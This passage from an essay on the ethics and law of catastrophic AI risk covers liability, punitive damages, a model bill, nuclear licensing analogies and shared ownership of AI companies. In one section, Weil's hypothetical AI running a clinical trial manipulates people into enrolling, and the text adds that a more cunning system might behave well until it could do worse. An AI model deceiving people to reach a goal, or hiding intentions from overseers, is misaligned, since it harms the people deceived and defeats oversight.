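Fletcher accepts a useful non-reciprocal risk only if the victims receive compensation, which is impossible after an extinction. Compensation may also be impossible after a smaller catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay all the damages it owes. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, the threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to avoid harms beyond what it can pay.

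Friedman mentions an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about eight times what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading. A company that caused a disaster on that scale would also lose much of its value, so its victims would have even less to collect.

A developer might be able to pay people in advance for a tiny risk of death, but not for a 1 percent risk. Suppose people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which values a life at $10 million. Paying 8.2 billion people for that risk would cost $82 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic raised by selling shares. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $820 trillion in total, several times what the world produces in a year. Even this is probably too low, since few people would accept a 1 percent chance of death at the rate they would take for tiny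 risks, and fewer still if their children would die with them.

Paying people in advance for a risk of extinction makes more sense than paying damages afterward, because extinction would leave no one to receive them. But people may refuse the payment, and sending them $10 anyway doesn't mean they have agreed to the risk.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He would start by holding them strictly liable, as the law does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. If a man runs someone over in a large SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had done the standard safety tests, not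 whether it should have built the system at all.

Weil would then add punitive damages whenever a system caused a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. This shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, but a more cunning one might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. Weil would make those responsible pay for the injuries and for the larger risk they took by training or deploying such a system.

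The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of near miss Weil has in mind. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate how likely similar agents were to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Weil wants safety researchers to develop one.

His proposal also depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can award punitive damages of $10 billion for each, which a large company could pay. If there are only ten, courts would have to award $1 trillion for each. Weil accepts that punitive damages probably wouldn't work in the second case, and that governments might then have to approve AI systems in advance, as they do drugs.

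Even if the cost of extinction were divided among 1,000 near misses, no company could pay it. At the same price per life, each near miss would cost $82 trillion. A developer that expected one near miss to bankrupt it might be very careful, but would have no further financial reason to care whether the larger danger was a million deaths or eight billion.

Weil's punitive damages are designed to deter companies, and they may do that well, but they don't compensate most of the people at risk. If a court awarded $10 billion to the patients in the clinical trial, everyone else the developer had endangered would get nothing. If it divided the money among everyone in the world, each person would get about $1.20.

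### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove that a developer had been careless or that its AI model had a defect.

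The bill would count harm as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over twelve months. The bill would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that its model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost on to its customers. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Developers that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

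A law like this would remove one obstacle that van der Merwe and colleagues identify, courts' reluctance to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Victims would still face another of their obstacles, the need to trace an injury to a particular model. Someone whose savings disappear may never learn that AI was involved.

The summary calls frontier development ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". This is an odd classification, since blasting is dangerous even when nobody gets hurt. It also means the bill doesn't cover near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face would presumably fall well below the threshold, and Hugging Face would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

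The summary also lists no requirement for developers to carry insurance. The bill could therefore entitle a million families to damages that the developer couldn't pay. Friedman would make the other frontier companies cover the shortfall, with the riskier companies paying more. Rivals would then have a financial reason to watch each other and share safety tools. The law could require a company to use up its own money first, to keep it from relying on its rivals' money. A harder problem is that one AI disaster might frighten investors away from the whole industry, leaving the other companies short of money just when they had to pay.

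Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, prefers mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks. Trout's ideal insurer would specialize in the few major developers and be jointly owned by them, so that it could learn which precautions worked. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.

Both proposals would get more money to survivors and might make companies more careful. But neither could compensate anyone after an extinction, so neither could satisfy Fletcher's condition for imposing that risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues favor using liability alongside regulation, but if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation, which lets officials demand precautions before anyone is harmed.

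## Whether a group can have permissions that none of its members has

A defender of pooling could drop the claim that individual permissions add up and still keep the conclusion. Perhaps a company, like a court or an army, is permitted to do things that none of its members may do, so its permission doesn't have to come from theirs.

### Copp's prime minister

The philosopher David Copp argued in 2007 that a group's obligations can differ from those of every one of its members. In *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, Botting (2011) sets out Copp's examples and defends a modest version of his view.

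In one example, someone holds a prime minister at gunpoint and tells her to release a prisoner or die. Only she has the authority to release him, so when she does, the government has released him. She has a duty not to free a dangerous man but also a strong reason to save her own life, and Copp thinks nobody could blame her for acting on it. The government faces no such threat, so on Copp's view it ought not to have released him, even though the prime minister did nothing wrong.

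Copp distinguishes a *pro tanto* obligation, which other considerations can outweigh, from an *all-things-considered* obligation, which is what someone ought to do once everything has been weighed. The prime minister and the government both have a pro tanto obligation to keep the man in prison, but only the prime minister's is outweighed.

Seumas Miller replied that the prime minister, in that role, has the same obligation as the government, but has an excuse as a private person. He also denied that the government was morally responsible, because the other ministers didn't know what was happening and couldn't have stopped it. Botting rejects both points, arguing that an obligation can't hold "all things considered" if it doesn't take the gun into account, and that Miller can't infer the government's innocence from its members' innocence without assuming that Copp is wrong.

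Kirk Ludwig thought the prime minister was to blame, though there might be no point in punishing her. She took the job voluntarily, and he thought the job required her to put her public duty before her life. This seems harsh, and Botting points out that whether the job requires this depends on the particular government's rules.

Ludwig has a better objection to another of Copp's cases, in which a prison board votes down new security measures and a riot follows. Copp supposes that each member who voted against the measures had a good private reason, so the board is to blame but the members aren't. Ludwig imagines that the board has only one member, Ted, with the same excuse, and says it would be odd to blame the board but excuse Ted. Botting thinks we can do that, because Ted's excuse is personal and the board doesn't share it. Copp answered both critics in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis*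 (2012).

Botting's answer makes it harder to defend pooling with Copp's thesis. If a board of one can have obligations of its own, a company with one owner can presumably have permissions of its own without needing millions of investors.

### Permissions instead of obligations

In Copp's cases, the group has an obligation from which its members are excused. A defender of pooling permissions needs the reverse case, in which a group may do something that none of its members may do.

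A group does seem able to have permissions that none of its members has. Suppose all five members of a town's planning committee have privately promised a café owner that they will vote against a rival café. Each would break a promise by voting for it, but the committee promised nothing, so it is free to approve the rival café. This fits Botting's explanation that a group's obligations can differ from its members' because the members have private reasons the group doesn't share.

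An investor's duty not to endanger humanity isn't private in this sense. He owes it to the people in danger, and would owe it even if he had never promised anyone anything. Those people have the same complaint against a company that endangers them.

A group can also reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI model, and they all agree that it must first pass three safety tests. They disagree about which test it failed.

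| | Weapons test | Hacking test | Deception test | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Second director | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Third director | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

If they vote on each test and then apply the rule, the company will release a model that every director thinks is unsafe. Copp used a similar puzzle about a university committee deciding whether to grant tenure. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group that reasons from its collective judgments to a conclusion deserves recognition as an agent in its own right. Botting disagrees, because the conclusion still comes from the members' own judgments and a rule they accept.

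Even if Pettit is right, the vote doesn't make the release permissible. The directors' rules determine what counts as the company's decision. The people the model might kill never agreed to those rules, and they have the same claim not to be endangered as before the vote.

### Locke on transferred power

Governments illustrate how a group can have permissions that its members lack better than companies do. A private citizen may not lock a burglar up for three years or take a fifth of his neighbor's income, but a state may do both.

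In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke denied that even states have powers of their own. He described a legislature's power as the joint power of the members of society and held that "nobody can transfer to another more power than he has in himself". This is close to Goodpaster's principle, applied to governments. Locke thought nobody has an arbitrary power to destroy his own life or take another person's, so a legislature can't have one either, however many people it represents.

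This view commits Locke to saying that people without a government may punish criminals themselves, since otherwise they would have no power to punish to give to the state. He expected some readers to find this "a very strange doctrine". Nozick similarly held that an association's powers are the sum of its members' rights.

If Locke is right, a company can't have a permission that its investors couldn't give it. Many people disagree and think states have powers their citizens never had. But they usually explain these powers by what a state does for the people it governs, such as protecting their rights or giving them an equal say in its laws. Being a group isn't enough to give a chess club, for example, permission to imprison people.

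### How nuclear power gets its permission

Nuclear power looks like a real example of successful pooling. Companies with large numbers of shareholders built many of America's reactors, and an accident at one could kill people who own no shares. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated the industry, estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. Yet most people don't think a utility wrongs its neighbors just by running a well-maintained plant.

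The utility's shareholders can't authorize it to switch the reactor on, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a federal license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now issues these licenses, and it may not issue one if it finds that the plant would endanger public health and safety. The owner can't transfer the license to another company without the commission's written consent. The commission has described its only mission as providing reasonable assurance that civilian nuclear power adequately protects the public and the environment.

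The license also has conditions. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, operators must keep their equipment and procedures within safe limits and regularly test and maintain the equipment.

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that compare the risk from a reactor with ordinary risks. The first goal is that, for an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. The second is that, for people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The agency has commonly put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about five in 10,000 a year, so the first goal allows a risk of about one in 2 million a year.

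The safety goal is based on the ordinary risk that people near the plant already face, whereas the pooling argument starts from the ordinary risk that owners may impose on others. If a utility doubled its number of shareholders, its pooled allowance would double, but the safety goal would not change.

The NRC notes that the policy statement setting out the goals was not a regulation, although it influenced how the agency decides whether existing plants need safety improvements. The goals limit the risk to individuals but do not directly limit how many people a single accident might kill.

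### Pooled insurance and capped liability

The nuclear industry does pool the cost of accidents. In the 1950s, companies were unwilling to build reactors if one disaster could bankrupt them, and private insurers wouldn't cover the whole loss. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the companies could owe.

The Act now provides two layers of funding. Since 2024, the operator of a large plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, every operator of a large reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge. Those figures date from an inflation adjustment in 2023. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total a little over $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

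The industry's liability ends at that total. If damages exceed it, Congress has promised to review what happened and do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public. After a serious release of radiation, companies must waive the defense that they were careful, so victims don't need to prove negligence. Friedman's proposal to have AI developers cover each other's unpaid damages has a similar structure.

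The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 disaster, roughly four times the total of the American fund.

People living near two planned nuclear plants, one in North Carolina and one in South Carolina, challenged the cap, arguing that it would leave victims without adequate compensation. A trial court agreed, but in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap as a reasonable way for Congress to encourage nuclear power, relying partly on Congress's promise to act if damages exceeded the cap. Even if the Court was too trusting, the dispute was about what Congress could do, so the number of Duke Power's shareholders was irrelevant.

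### People abroad and future generations

A license is more than a company's own assurance because the authority that issues it answers, at least partly, to the people in danger. Americans who live near a reactor vote for the Congress that created the NRC, and anyone whose interests a license may affect can request a hearing. The NRC also consulted the public about its safety goals. It sponsored two public workshops in 1981, then collected comments and held four public meetings in 1982, according to its *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001). People who opposed the goals may not have got what they wanted, but they could attend these meetings, whereas they would have been excluded from a shareholders' meeting.

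None of this helps people in other countries. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of north Wales, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep from some farms there until 2012. The Soviet government had permitted the reactor, and Welsh farmers wouldn't have had a vote even if the Soviet Union had been a perfect democracy.

Locke asked how a government could punish a foreigner who had never consented to its laws. He answered that it has no more power over him than every person naturally has over every other. If he is right, a government issuing a license has no more power than a private person to permit a company to endanger people abroad.

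In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin considered the more demanding idea that everyone whom a decision might affect should have a say in it. He argued that nearly everyone in the world should then have a say in nearly everything. That conclusion is much easier to take seriously for a technology that might kill everyone than for a single power station.

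Countries can deal with some of this by treaty. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its members to notify and consult their neighbors about projects, including nuclear plants, that could do serious environmental damage across a border, but it doesn't give the neighbors a veto.

Officials can try to protect people who don't exist yet, but they can't give them a hearing. The Environmental Protection Agency originally planned to limit radiation from a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, for 10,000 years. A federal appeals court rejected that period in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which thought the greatest danger might come much later. The agency then extended the period to a million years. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made future people's lack of consent part of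 her case against burying the waste permanently.

These doubts are more serious for frontier AI than for reactors, since no government answers to everyone whom an AI catastrophe might kill. Perhaps nobody now has the authority to license such a risk. If so, developers don't have permission to impose it, and the authority to license it doesn't revert to their shareholders, who answer to even fewer of the people in danger than a government does.

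### Open global investment

Another way to give people abroad a say is to let them own part of the company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules while people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. He calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo roughly approximates, and says he is not highly confident in it.

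In his most detailed example, one American corporation leads the field. Anyone can buy ordinary shares, but shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A foreign country could own perhaps 20 percent of the company. Governments would promise not to seize the company, and some of its data centers would be abroad to make it harder to seize. The American government could still block unsafe products or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

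Bostrom thinks established property law may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for the purpose. Rival countries that owned part of the company would have a little less reason to race against it, and powerful people who owned shares would have a reason to protect everyone's property rights. He also thinks the model is practical, because existing companies could adopt much of it right away, whereas a new international organization might take decades to set up.

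Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than nationalization. If the United States took over AGI development and gave every American an equal stake, 95.8 percent of the world's people would have none. He compares the two arrangements by their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Equal stakes for Americans alone would give a coefficient of about 0.96, while he estimates that the coefficient for global stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

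That comparison covers profits and influence but not danger. Extinction caused by an AI system would kill people whether or not they held shares, so the risk is spread almost equally however unequal the shares are. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. He suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them, and argues that the realistic alternatives would probably give them even less. That is a good reason to prefer his model to those alternatives, but it doesn't explain why anyone may put a farmer in Malawi at risk.

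Bostrom doesn't claim to answer her. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that the model wouldn't suit someone who wanted to stop AGI completely, and said that the paper doesn't address whether developing AGI is desirable. His model also relies on the host government to decide what is too dangerous, so it raises the same problem about people abroad as a nuclear license does.

In the same discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the proposal seemed to legitimize giving great wealth or extra influence over the future to founders and early investors, who he thought had made that future worse by increasing the risk of human extinction. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to contribute to that risk. Bostrom replied that the founders and early investors had invested under the existing rules, so there should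 be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards, though governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily.

This is a fair reply about who should keep the money. But if Dai is right that the early investors did something wrong, selling some of their shares to the public later doesn't make what they did permissible. Dai also recalled that a manager would have voted for all the investors like him, so he could have put in money and taken profits without any say over the danger.

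### If every adult owned a share

Now suppose that each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults owns one share in a single AI company. By the earlier road figures, their pooled permissions would still cover only about a one-in-17,000 chance per year of killing everyone. Yet the company's position seems much better than that of a company with a hundred million investors, because most of the people it endangers are now its owners.

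Owning a share in the company doesn't mean that someone has consented to the danger. If the company mailed everyone a share, the recipients wouldn't have agreed to anything, just as the nurse whose pension fund bought AI stocks hasn't. If they all understood the danger and freely accepted it, the company would have a strong defense, at least against complaints from the adults. (Locke would have rejected even this, since he thought people had no right to destroy themselves.) But that defense would depend on each person having waived her own claim not to be endangered, which she could have done by signing a letter, without owning anything.

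A single refusal matters far more if the company relies on consent than if it adds up permissions. Under the pooling formula, if one adult out of 5.8 billion drops out, the allowance falls by less than a billionth. With consent, the company can't justify imposing the risk on the woman who refused, even though everyone else agreed.

The shareholders could vote instead. If 60 percent voted to go ahead, about 2.3 billion adults would have to accept a danger they had voted against. Perhaps a majority of the world's people could have the authority to impose that danger if everyone had an equal say and the decision had to be made for all of them together. But this would be the authority of something like a world government, and owning a share is an unusual basis for belonging to one. People who buy stock accept that a majority may approve a merger, but they don't usually agree that it may risk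 their lives.

Votes don't add up in the way that pooling requires either. A mayor who wins a referendum on a new bridge with 90 percent of the vote isn't allowed to build one nearly twice as dangerous as she could have built with just over 50 percent.

The votes might not stay equal for long if people could sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry.

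Sharing the profits with everyone may matter because it could bring the company closer to meeting Hansson's condition that a system of risk-taking should benefit each person it endangers. At $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, a $345 share would compensate for a risk of about one in 29,000. But people can receive the gains without owning shares. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, whether or not they own stock in an oil company. And if the AI company's expected profits fell by half, the gains would justify less risk, even though there would be just as many shareholders with just as much permission to drive.

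The company would still need to justify itself to about 2.4 billion children, who own no shares and are too young to consent or vote. A mother may agree to a dangerous operation for her sick son because he needs it, but she may not expose him to the same danger for a dividend, even if she offers to give up driving in return.
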